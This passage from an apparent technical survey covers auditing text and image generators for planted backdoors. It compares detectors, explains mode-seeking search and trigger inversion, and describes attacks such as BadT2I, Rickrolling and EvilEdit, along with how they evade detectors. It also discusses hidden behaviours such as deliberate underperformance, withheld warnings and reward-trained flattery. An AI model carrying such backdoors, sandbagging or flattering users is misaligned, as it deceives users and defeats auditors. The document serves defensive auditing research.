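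A rough calculation shows what this means for a rule like ConfGuard's. Suppose that 60% of tokens pass the threshold and that they are scattered at random. The expected number of runs of at least 11 in a text of $n$ tokens is then

$$0.6^{11}\,\bigl(1 + 0.4\,(n - 11)\bigr)$$

This gives about 0.06 for 50 tokens, the maximum in the ConfGuard tests, and about 1.4 for 1,000 tokens, so a typical long reply would set off the alarm. Low-entropy tokens also tend to cluster, as in a line of code, which makes long runs even more likely.

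Wang and colleagues tested whether the model also assigns equally high probabilities to its ordinary training examples by running ConfGuard on 2,000 of them from each data set. The false alarm rates were mostly similar to those on new text, so two to five passes through an ordinary example did not usually lock it. Benign text that is repeated thousands of times in training, such as a standard disclaimer or a company's greeting, would presumably become as locked as a planted sentence. The clean answers in both question sets did share the pattern "The answer is", but it is too short to fill the counter.

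An auditor can rule out many of these false alarms by comparing the flagged strings across unrelated prompts. A planted sentence recurs word for word, while predictable code and formulas change with the prompt. Disclaimers also recur, so someone has to read them to decide whether they are harmless.

### Images in which only one attribute is fixed

Image generators have no token probabilities to monitor, so detectors compare whole outputs. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a prompt contains a trigger by appending random phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", generating an image for each variant, and using CLIP embeddings to score how similar the images are to one another. An added phrase considerably changes the image from a clean prompt, but if the prompt contains a trigger whose target is one particular picture of a cat, the model keeps returning that picture.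 A prompt counts as triggered if its score exceeds a threshold set using 20 clean prompts.

On text-to-image models, UFID's AUC was 0.94 to 0.96 for a backdoor that returns one fixed picture, but only 0.81 to 0.82 for one that replaces dogs with a specific toy cat. Detection also depended heavily on the embedding. In one set of tests on the fixed-picture backdoor, AUCs were 0.90 to 0.97 with various versions of CLIP, but 0.64 to 0.68 with networks trained to classify photographs.

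Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the test works poorly when triggered images are as varied as clean ones. In one such backdoor, BadT2I, the trigger is an invisible character, and the model draws a bicycle whenever the prompt contains both that character and the word "motorbike". The bicycles vary in colour and setting, as motorbikes do.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, measured how little this changes the overall similarity. For a fixed-image backdoor, the average similarity rose from 0.817 on clean prompts to 0.945 on triggered ones. For a version of BadT2I that turns dogs into cats, it rose from 0.748 to 0.757. The size of the second change is easy to understand if one imagines that a share $w$ of the embedding's squared length describes the animal and the rest describes everything else. The similarity of two images is then

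$$s = w\,s_{\text{animal}} + (1 - w)\,s_{\text{rest}}$$

With $w = 0.05$ and both parts at 0.75, making the animal identical in every picture raises the total by only 0.0125. Real embeddings don't divide so neatly, but most of the rises Li and colleagues report for replaced objects, inserted patches and changed styles are similar, between about 0.007 and 0.018. The exception is the dog-to-cat version of an attack called Rickrolling, which raised the similarity by 0.13. According to Guan and colleagues, this version makes the model treat every triggered prompt as the same fixed text, so the whole scene can be similar across pictures, not just the animal.

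Li and colleagues' own detector, BlackMirror, therefore examines individual features of the image. Its first stage, MirrorMatch, compares the prompt with the image. A language model lists the objects the prompt mentions. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, lists the objects in the image several times, and the detector keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. Suppose the prompt is "A dog sleeps on a bed near the window" plus the invisible trigger, and the image shows a cat on a bed by a window. The bed and the window match, but the cat is new and the dog is missing, so both are suspicious.

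Most mismatches are harmless, since image models often add a tree or leave out an umbrella. The second stage, MirrorVerify, tests whether a mismatch persists. It randomly removes matching objects from the prompt, here the bed or the window, which changes the scene but should leave the trigger in place. It then generates $N = 5$ new images and asks the vision-language model whether each contains a cat. From the model's scores for "yes" and "no", it computes a probability for image $i$ and object $o$:

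$$s^{(i)}(o) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

The *stability score* of a new object is the average of these probabilities over the five images. For a missing object, it is the average of $1 - s^{(i)}(o)$. The detector takes the highest score among all the suspicious objects and reports a backdoor if it exceeds 0.999. An average over five images can exceed 0.999 only if every image scores above 0.995, so a single image can rule an object out. The detector also runs parallel checks for unexpected styles and pasted-in patches.

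The next table compares the two detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Caught" is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flagged.

| Planted behaviour (attack) | UFID: caught | UFID: false alarms | BlackMirror: caught | BlackMirror: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced (BadT2I) | 76% | 52% | 90% | 14% |
| Object replaced (EvilEdit) | 67% | 38% | 86% | 10% |
| Object replaced (PaaS) | 74% | 52% | 96% | 0% |
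| Object replaced (Rickrolling) | 100% | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Fixed image (VillanDiffusion) | 83% | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| Patch inserted (BadT2I) | 84% | 60% | 96% | 16% |
| Style changed (Rickrolling) | 65% | 68% | 100% | 20% |
| Style changed (BadT2I) | 88% | 60% | 96% | 28% |
| Average | 80% | 49% | 95% | 15% |

UFID was better balanced only for the fixed image. For one of the style changes, it flagged clean prompts slightly more often than triggered ones. BlackMirror's advantage comes mainly from its second stage. Without that stage, its average false alarm rate was 93%. A mismatch is therefore very weak evidence until the auditor knows that it persists when the rest of the picture changes. The mode is in one attribute, such as the animal's species, while the other attributes vary normally.

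This helps only if the auditor examines the right attribute in enough detail. In a second round of tests, BlackMirror caught only 52% of the prompts that turned motorbikes into bicycles, perhaps because the language model sometimes treated the two as the same. The detector also assumes that the creator replaced an object, inserted a patch or changed the style. The likeness adapter does none of these when somebody asks for "a woman in a park". The picture matches the prompt, but the woman's face is the same across seeds, which an auditor would notice by comparing face embeddings.

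An attacker could also vary the target deliberately. When Guan and colleagues mixed ordinary images into the set of targets, UFID's performance declined, but the backdoor also stopped producing the intended picture. That matters to an attacker who needs one exact image, but not to one who would accept any picture of a cat.

UFID and BlackMirror check individual prompts at run time, as ConfGuard checks individual replies. A website could use them to block suspicious requests, but they can't detect a hidden behaviour until somebody enters the trigger. Their results show that a hidden behaviour can be recognisable once it is active, but not how an auditor would activate it.

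### Bringing the behaviour out without the trigger

This is easier than guessing the exact trigger for two reasons. The first is that many other inputs can trigger the same behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) analysed data from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition to find triggers in a backdoored language model. Substitute triggers produced the planted behaviour about 99% of the time. But a search for substitutes usually starts from a known target, so this figure doesn't measure how hard it is for an auditor to find one when the target is also unknown.

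The other is that training on a target can make it more likely even in the absence of any trigger. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, use this to test whole vision-language models. In their example, a backdoored model mentions a dog whenever a picture contains the trigger. They observed that the model also develops a general tendency to say "dog", which normally stays hidden because the picture outweighs it. To expose the tendency, they add noise to an ordinary picture $V$, giving $V'$, and choose each next token $y$ by the score

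$$\ell_{\text{new}}(y) = (1 + \lambda)\,\ell(y \mid x, V') - \lambda\,\ell(y \mid x, V)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a token, $x$ is the question and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the picture shows a car. If "car" scores 7 with the clear picture and 3 with the noisy one, its new score is −1. If "dog" scores 2 and 5, its new score is 8. The procedure favours words that the model would produce without evidence.

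Guo and colleagues generate a second description with a method that suppresses such words, keep the tokens that appear only in the first description, and pool them over 100 ordinary photographs. These tokens should be varied in a clean model, whereas a single word tends to dominate in a backdoored one. The detection score is therefore the difference in frequency between the most common token and the next. It was more than 90% accurate in tests with six attacks and three models.

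The method searches for a mode across many inputs, and it is the most direct support here for the idea that an auditor can find a hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger or the target. However, the attack must have a specific target word, the auditor needs access to the model's scores, and Guo and colleagues used a known backdoored model to help set the detection threshold. For longer planted texts, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a related approach that supplies a possible first token after ordinary prompts and checks whether the model produces the rest of the text, although in practice the true target can drop out of the top position.

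Other evidence suggests that a behaviour can stay well hidden. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, models with the gibberish backdoor produced no more gibberish than clean models when the trigger was absent. This is consistent with HalluProbe, because the share of finished replies that are gibberish is a coarse measure. A small rise in the probability of some tokens could leave that share unchanged and still show up in the scores.

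### Doing worse or holding back

Some hidden behaviours make a model deliberately underperform. This can easily make its outputs more varied, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose a model answers four-option questions correctly but chooses at random after a trigger. The entropy of its answer rises from almost 0 to 2 bits. A model that refuses with a fixed sentence would be easier to spot, although harmless models also have standard refusals.

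Withheld information is even harder to detect. For example, a model that reviews code might leave out warnings about one company's products. Each reply can be fluent, different from the others and correct in everything it mentions. BlackMirror can detect that a dog is missing from an image because the prompt asked for one, but a request to review code does not list the faults that the review should mention.

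An auditor can look for changes in either direction, including unexpected rises in entropy or falls in accuracy. This works for gibberish and random answers when the trigger is present. To detect omissions, the auditor needs either tasks with known answers or a reference model whose replies include what the suspect model leaves out, and neither method is a search for modes.

### Behaviours learned from rewards

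Many models also go through *reinforcement learning*, in which they generate their own replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A common version adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a reward $r$ and a penalty strength $\beta$, the ideal result is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this stage. Two replies with the same reward keep the same relative probability as before. If only one string earns a high reward, the outputs can narrow to that string. If any flattering reply earns it, the model can become consistently flattering while its wording stays as varied as flattery was before.

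Reinforcement learning also can't reward a behaviour until the model produces it by chance, and text that the model only reads during this training may leave no trace. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, tested this while studying whether outsiders can tell that a company has used their private documents in reinforcement learning. They inserted a *canary*, a random string of ten tokens, into documents. They then trained 30 small models with access to the documents and 30 without, and compared the string's probability between the two groups. The AUC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

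However, the string was in the documents, not in the replies that earned rewards. The result shows that this kind of training did not make the models memorise what they read, but it is weaker evidence about deliberately rewarded behaviours.

The study's main experiment comes closer to that case. Chen and colleagues put a marker in 1% of the training documents. When the marker was present, they slightly raised the reward for replies that contained an odd pattern, such as a row of emojis or a meaningless word in capitals. The test distinguished 50 models trained on the documents from 50 trained without them with an AUROC of 0.756. At a false alarm rate of at most 10%, it detected 67% of the models trained on the documents.

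The effect behind this figure was tiny. The marker raised the logarithm of the pattern's probability by about 0.08, so a pattern that would otherwise appear once in a million replies would appear about 1.08 times in a million. Chen and colleagues could measure the change because they had chosen both the marker and the pattern and could read the token probabilities. An auditor who knew neither the marker nor the pattern would have no concentrated output to find.

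They also kept the extra reward small to imitate an outsider with little influence over the training. Someone who controlled the training could reward one reply much more strongly and on far more examples. According to the formula, that reply could become as concentrated as a sentence planted by ordinary fine-tuning, as long as the model produced it often enough at the start for training to reinforce it.

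## Mode-seeking objectives and distributional fidelity

To find concentrated outputs faster than plain sampling does, an auditor needs a search that optimises a *mode-seeking objective*, which favours those outputs over coverage of the whole distribution. The search therefore loses *distributional fidelity*, which is how closely a set of outputs reflects what the model produces and how often. For example, if a search returns the same hidden face on every run, the auditor still cannot tell whether one user in ten or one in ten million would see it.

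### The two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on which of the two comes first. Let $p$ be the model's distribution and $q$ a simpler one that somebody fits to it:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right] \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

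Forward KL averages over the model's outputs, so it becomes large if $q$ gives very little probability to something the model produces. Reverse KL averages over the outputs of $q$, so a region that $q$ leaves out adds nothing to the average. The choice between them matters when $q$ is too simple to match $p$ exactly, since otherwise both divergences reach zero at $q = p$.

The best forward fit of a single Gaussian to the earlier mixture, which has 99% of its mass in a broad Gaussian and 1% in a narrow one, matches the mixture's overall mean and variance. In one dimension, with the narrow part at a distance of 20, the fit has a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of about 2.2 and a divergence of 0.77. Using the broad Gaussian alone would give a divergence of 1.96. The hidden 1% therefore more than doubles the width of the fit, but the result is a single wide bell curve with almost no density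 at 20, so it does not reveal the hidden mode.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on examples minimises forward KL, so training pushes a flexible enough model to learn even a behaviour that appears in 1% of the examples.

If the fitted Gaussian matches the broad part, the mixture's density is 0.99 times the Gaussian's wherever the Gaussian has appreciable probability, so the reverse KL divergence is $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. If it matches the narrow part, the factor is only 0.01 and the divergence is $\log(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6. These figures are the same in any number of dimensions. The best reverse fit therefore matches the part with more mass and misses the hidden one, whereas ascent on the density can find the narrow part, which has the higher peak in three or more dimensions.

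A reverse fit that starts near the narrow part may still stay there. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) explains that well-separated peaks each have their own local minimum.

The result also changes if the fit has a fixed width. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 still has a reverse KL divergence of 4.6 when it matches the narrow part. At the centre of the broad part, its divergence is about 1.8 per dimension, which is lower than 4.6 in two dimensions (3.6) but higher in three (5.4) and much higher in ten (18.1). So in high dimensions, a narrow probe finds the hidden part that a fit free to widen would miss.

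All of these procedures are called "mode-seeking", although they can produce opposite results on the same distribution. The term has another meaning in research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. There, the "mode-seeking" regulariser rewards a generator for returning different images when its random input changes, which makes the outputs more diverse.

### Sharpening whole replies

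Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to concentrate a language model's distribution without training it. They raise the probability of every complete reply to a power $\alpha > 1$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

This is the *power distribution*. As $\alpha$ grows, its mass concentrates on the most probable reply. Karan and Du used it to seek better answers to mathematics and coding problems, but it can also make a rare fixed sentence prominent.

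Suppose a planted sentence has a probability of 0.001, and a million ordinary sentences share the rest equally, at just under 0.000001 each. Squaring the probabilities gives the planted sentence a weight of $10^{-6}$ and each ordinary sentence a weight of about $10^{-12}$, so the million ordinary sentences together also weigh about $10^{-6}$. The planted sentence now has about half of the total weight, and an auditor who could sample from this distribution would need 5 samples instead of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

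The last column of the table shows what happens if the hidden behaviour has the same total probability spread over 1,000 different wordings.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Share of one planted sentence | Share of 1,000 planted wordings together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Sharpening could help an auditor find the reply of a model that always answers with the same fixed sentence, but not a tendency to flatter users in ever-changing words. Each flattering wording is no more probable than an ordinary sentence, so sharpening does not make it stand out.

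### Why a low temperature is not the same

Most programs that run language models have a *temperature* setting. A temperature of $1/\alpha$ raises the probability of each possible next token to the power $\alpha$ and rescales at every position. It is easy to assume that this produces the power distribution, but Karan and Du proved that it doesn't. If $z$ stands for a possible continuation after the next token $v$, the relative weights of $v$ are

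$$\text{power distribution: } \sum_z p(v, z)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{temperature: } \Bigl(\sum_z p(v, z)\Bigr)^\alpha$$

The power distribution gives a token a high weight if it leads to a reply that is probable by itself, whereas temperature sampling weights the token only by the total probability of its continuations, however many replies share that probability.

For planted text the difference can be drastic. Suppose the million ordinary sentences start with 100 different words, equally often, while the planted sentence has a unique first word. That word has a probability of 0.1%, compared with about 1% for each of the others. Sampling at a temperature of 1/2 reduces the planted sentence's probability tenfold, to about 0.01%, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole sentences raises it to 50%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, never produces the planted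 sentence, even though it is about 1,000 times more probable than any other sentence.

The gap is sometimes narrower. *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-token example in which replies that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain have a total probability of 0.213 under the power distribution with $\alpha = 2$, and 0.308 at a temperature of 1/2.

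### What the samplers do in practice

The sum in the power distribution runs over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it or sample from it directly. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way around this. The program starts with some reply $y$, picks a random position, generates a new ending from there, and accepts the new reply $y'$ with a probability that depends on how likely both versions are. If each proposal is a completely new reply from the unsharpened model, the rule simplifies to

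$$A = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right)$$

In the example with $\alpha = 2$, the program always accepts the planted sentence when it is proposed, and then rejects about 999 of every 1,000 attempts to replace it. But the sentence is proposed only once in 1,000 tries, as in plain sampling. The sharpened objective therefore changes what the search keeps but does little to help it find the planted sentence sooner. Karan and Du also allow low-temperature proposals, which in this example would make the planted sentence take ten times longer to appear.

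*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. One of them extends 64 partial replies in parallel, dropping improbable ones and duplicating probable ones. With $\alpha = 4$, the effective number of replies fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final 64 replies had only 6 distinct beginnings. A much simpler rule, which kept the 4 most probable of 16 partial replies after every 64 tokens, did almost as well. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 70.0% with this rule, 70.6% with the more elaborate sampler and 39.0% without sharpening.

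A sampler that behaves like a search may be enough for an auditor who only wants to find a highly probable string. However, the string's count among those 64 replies cannot be used as an estimate of its frequency in the model, or even in the power distribution.

Talwar and colleagues also trained adapters to match the power distribution directly. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, mild sharpening ($\alpha = 1.5$) raised the chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem was correct, while stronger sharpening lowered it. An auditor looking for several rare outputs might therefore do better with a mild exponent, though nobody seems to have tested this on hidden behaviours.

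### Score distillation and phantom modes

A diffusion model does not provide a cheap way to read off the probability of a finished image. Methods that search for probable images therefore use the network that predicts noise. Researchers introduced *score distillation* in 2022, mainly to create three-dimensional objects from text prompts. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw the current image $x$ from a set of adjustable parameters $\vartheta$, which may describe a 3D object or just a flat picture.
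2. Add random noise $\varepsilon$ of random strength, giving $x_t$.
3. Use the diffusion model to predict the noise, given the prompt $c$.
4. Subtract the true noise from the prediction, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference.

The average adjustment follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\vartheta L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[w(t)\,\bigl(\varepsilon_\phi(x_t; c, t) - \varepsilon\bigr)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \vartheta}\right]$$

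where $\varepsilon_\phi$ is the model's prediction and $w(t)$ sets the weight of each noise level. If the image contains something that doesn't fit the prompt, the model tends to count it as noise, and the adjustment removes it.

*Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking* (Thamizharasan, Chatzis et al., 2025) describes this as using KL divergence to fit a Gaussian centred on $x$ to the model's distribution. Only the centre can move, so the method resembles the fixed-width fit above, repeated at many noise levels. One might expect it to find narrow modes, and other researchers have called it mode-seeking.

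Thamizharasan and colleagues dispute this. They reconstructed the function that score distillation optimises in two dimensions and found that its best points didn't coincide with the peaks of the distribution. Some were *phantom modes*, which lie far from any of the data. A likely cause is that the function averages over noise levels. Strong noise merges separate peaks, so a point between two of them can have a good average value even though the model never produces anything there.

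### Mean-shift distillation

Their alternative adapts *mean shift*, an older method for finding clusters. Given some samples $y_i$ and a current point $x$, mean shift moves $x$ to a weighted average of the samples in which the closest ones count most:

$$x' = \frac{\sum_i G_\lambda(x - y_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i G_\lambda(x - y_i)}, \qquad G_\lambda(u) = e^{-\|u\|^2/\lambda^2}$$

Each step moves the point uphill on a smoothed version of the density, and the bandwidth $\lambda$ determines how far away a sample can be and still influence the point. For example, with samples at 1, 2 and 9, a current point of 3 and a bandwidth of 2, the weights are 0.37, 0.78 and 0.0001, so the point moves to 1.68. After more steps it settles at about 1.5, between the two nearby samples, while the one at 9 has practically no influence.

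With a diffusion model, an auditor would have to generate an enormous number of images before any landed near $x$. Thamizharasan and colleagues avoid this by adding a pull towards $x$ during denoising, so that the finished sample $y$ is both probable under the model and close to $x$. They then move $x$ in the direction $y - x$ and repeat. The bandwidth starts large, which lets early samples range widely, and shrinks over time. The search can stop when new samples hardly differ from $x$.

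They compared the methods on a two-dimensional, fractal-like distribution with most of its probability in narrow branches. *Precision* is the share of generated points that lie where there are real data. *Recall* is the share of the real data that lies in the region the generated points cover. Each cell of the table gives precision, then recall. The first row uses an *ideal denoiser*, which they computed exactly from the training points, so imperfect training cannot explain its results.

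| Denoiser | Ordinary sampling | Score distillation | Mean-shift distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.33 |
| Trained network | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.42 |
| Trained network with guidance | 0.97 / 0.44 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.40 |

Nearly all the points that mean shift finds are real, but they cover only a third of the data in the ideal case. Score distillation fails on both precision and recall, although this depends on the shape of the distribution. On a pinwheel-shaped distribution with an ideal denoiser, its precision was 0.85 and its recall was 0.03.

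Low recall is unavoidable for methods of this kind. As Thamizharasan and colleagues point out, an optimiser that converges ends at isolated points, however spread out the distribution is. An auditor also cannot use the number of searches that end at a given point to measure probability mass, because that number depends on where the searches started and how large an area leads uphill to that point.

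Moving from two dimensions to real image models is difficult. With Stable Diffusion, mean shift needed two workarounds for numerical problems. Its images were closer to ordinary samples than score distillation's were, with an FID (a distance between two sets of images) of 114 compared with 199. But they matched their prompts much less closely than ordinary samples did, scoring 32.6 compared with 44.1 on a CLIP-based measure.

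Thamizharasan and colleagues also used prompts throughout their image tests, because distillation without a prompt is hard for images. This seriously limits the method for an auditor. With the likeness adapter and the prompt "a woman in a park", mean shift should lead to a typical picture for that prompt, and would show the hidden woman only if the prompt already tended to produce images of her.

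A literature search found no audit that used score distillation or mean-shift distillation to find hidden behaviours. Qiu and colleagues' method for adapters instead searches for suitable prompts and generates the images by ordinary sampling.

### Guidance

The last row of the table shows that even ordinary sampling can be partly mode-seeking. Most image generators use *classifier-free guidance*, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the program runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

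$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image and $w$ is the guidance strength, with $w = 0$ meaning no guidance. At each noise level the formula corresponds to the density $p(z_t \mid c)^{1+w}/\,p(z_t)^w$, which looks like a power distribution with a correction. However, the finished images are not guaranteed to follow this density.

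In the two-dimensional test, guidance raised precision from 0.95 to 0.97 compared with ordinary sampling, but lowered recall from 0.96 to 0.44. Autoguidance, which replaces the unprompted prediction with that of a weaker version of the model, kept recall at 0.79 with a precision of 0.96.

This makes high output coherence harder to interpret. If fifty pictures look alike, the cause may be the model, the guidance or both. Turning guidance off isn't a good solution, because Stable Diffusion's unguided pictures are noticeably bad, according to Thamizharasan and colleagues, and users would rarely see them. It makes more sense to use the same guidance strength for the adapter and the base model, preferably the strength users normally choose, so that at least a change in settings isn't mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

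### The densest outputs are often useless

Even a perfect search for the most probable output could return something of little use to an auditor. Karczewski and colleagues found high-density images that were degenerate in different ways, depending on the noise level at which their method switched from normal sampling to seeking high density. Switching at high noise produced blank images, and switching at low noise produced blurry pictures. Switching at moderate noise produced cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons.

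They also blurred photographs of faces by different amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 such images, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size. Six sevenths of these images were blurred versions, so the correlation partly repeats the blurring result. Still, it suggests that an auditor who ranked images by likelihood would rank a blank wall above a sharp portrait of the hidden woman.

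Language models have a similar problem. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) summarises work from 2019 and 2020 in which exact searches for the most probable translation often returned an empty string, and greedy decoding got stuck in repetitions. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is about 0.00003, and nearly every real sequence contains some tails. Ordinary text likewise contains occasional surprises that the most probable text lacks.

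*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) computed the exact modes of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. When it wasn't empty, it often repeated the prompt. Two fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts.

They argue that a bad output can be the most probable one even if a model has learned its data perfectly. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$, and each bad output has a probability of $\epsilon/10$. The bad outputs are the most probable once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a trillion, ordinary sampling would produce a bad output once in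 a trillion replies, but an exact search for the most probable output would always return one.

Mode-seeking favours a planted sentence for the same reason it favours such defects, so a defect can outrank the planted sentence. In the earlier example, suppose the model also returns an empty reply with a probability of 0.002. Squaring the probabilities then gives the empty reply a share of about 67% and the planted sentence about 17%. With higher exponents, the planted sentence's share falls back to almost zero.

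Excluding the known defects can help. When Yoshida and colleagues searched only among outputs of one fixed length, the modes of a translation model and a story model were nearly always fluent, as long as the length wasn't too short. Methods that search for planted text include penalties for the same purpose. But an odd mode can also come from fine-tuning rather than from a defect of the search. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's most probable reply was a harmless placeholder meaning "no output", which presumably came from its fine-tuning data.

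Newer training methods haven't removed the problem. When Talwar and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B to match its own power distribution, its replies became very short, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole reply. The approximate samplers had avoided this only because they didn't reach their target distribution.

### Models that training has already sharpened

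Some models are already unusually concentrated before the audit begins. Reinforcement learning with a reward $r$ and a penalty strength $\beta$ ideally turns the starting model $p_0$ into a distribution proportional to $p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. Talwar and colleagues use the reward $\beta(\alpha - 1)\log p_0(y \mid x)$, which makes this the power distribution, so rewarding a model for its own most probable replies is the same as sharpening it.

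Rewards for correct or popular answers can also narrow the outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this often follows from the objective itself, even when training succeeds. A reply's probability under the optimal policy depends exponentially on its reward divided by $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, so a small difference in reward can have a large effect. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they give as an example of a weak penalty, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a reply's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

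Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL penalty affects diversity. The penalty is normally a reverse KL, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to this. In experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with a reverse-KL penalty led to a single style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty led to several. GX-Chen and colleagues found that either direction can lead to collapse and that the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards matter more. The 2025 experiments are consistent with this finding, since a forward-KL penalty may help in some settings without preventing collapse in general.

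Researchers disagree less about weak penalties. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy.

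For an auditor, this means that concentrated outputs are weaker evidence of a hidden behaviour in a model that has gone through reinforcement learning. One possible way to recognise general sharpening comes from Potraghloo and colleagues. If training has only sharpened a model by an exponent $a$, its token probabilities in a given context $c$ should satisfy

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(v \mid c) = a\,\log p_{\text{base}}(v \mid c) - \log Z(c)$$

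where $Z(c)$ is a constant for that context. Plotted against each other, the two sets of log probabilities form a straight line with slope $a$. Models that Potraghloo and colleagues had trained to sharpen their outputs had slopes between 1.19 and 2.02. A planted token should instead appear as a single point far above the line, because its probability has risen much more than the base model's would predict. They did not test the measure on hidden behaviours.

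Collapse is also a risk for auditors who use reinforcement learning in their search. A model trained to write prompts that expose hidden behaviours could converge on one successful prompt and miss a second behaviour. GX-Chen and colleagues reduce such collapse by raising the reward for good outputs that the starting model rarely produces.

### From a found mode to a frequency

The practical rule is to search with a sharpened objective, then estimate how often the behaviour occurs and how harmful it is. These estimates should use samples generated from realistic prompts at the temperature or guidance users would normally have.

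For a fixed string in a language model, the token probabilities at the normal temperature give its exact frequency for a given prompt. For paraphrases and images, the frequency has to be estimated by sampling. If $k$ of $n$ ordinary outputs show the behaviour, the estimate is $k/n$. If none do, the frequency is probably below $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Suppose the search has found the woman in the likeness adapter, but she doesn't appear in 3,000 pictures from everyday prompts. Her frequency for those prompts is then probably below 0.1%. A service that generates ten million pictures a day from such prompts could still produce up to 10,000 pictures of her daily.

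The auditor should estimate the behaviour's frequency separately for any carrier prompt the search has found, because the people most likely to misuse the adapter are those who know its trigger word. A low frequency among everyday prompts would therefore not justify leaving the adapter online.

Ordinary samples are also the better basis for judging harm, because the highest-density picture of the woman may be a smooth, slightly blurred portrait against a plain wall, while ordinary samples from the same prompt could show her clearly recognisable and undressed.

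## Finding inputs that make an image generator's outputs agree

A hidden behaviour in an image generator is easiest to recognise once it is active, because different seeds then give similar pictures. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can therefore search for inputs that make the pictures similar. Researchers first tried this on backdoors triggered by a pattern in the starting noise. Searching over prompts came later and is harder, but it matters more for shared adapters.

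### Recovering a trigger from the noise

Some diffusion models take no prompt and turn random noise into an image, such as a face. An attacker can train such a model so that noise with a white square added always becomes one particular picture, like a pink hat. Noise without the square still gives ordinary, varied faces. *Trigger inversion* means working out the added pattern from the model alone.

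An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, made use of a side effect of this training. The picture of the hat contains no white square, so the network has to remove the trigger during generation, and it removes some at every step. If an auditor adds the right pattern $\tau$ to the noise, the network's average prediction should therefore shift by a fixed multiple of $\tau$. Their search looks for the pattern that minimises

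$$L(\tau) = \bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[M(\varepsilon + \tau,\, T)] - \lambda\tau\,\bigr\|$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $M(\cdot, T)$ is the network's prediction at the first and noisiest step $T$, and $\lambda$ is set to 0.5. Using only this step saves running the whole generation for every candidate.

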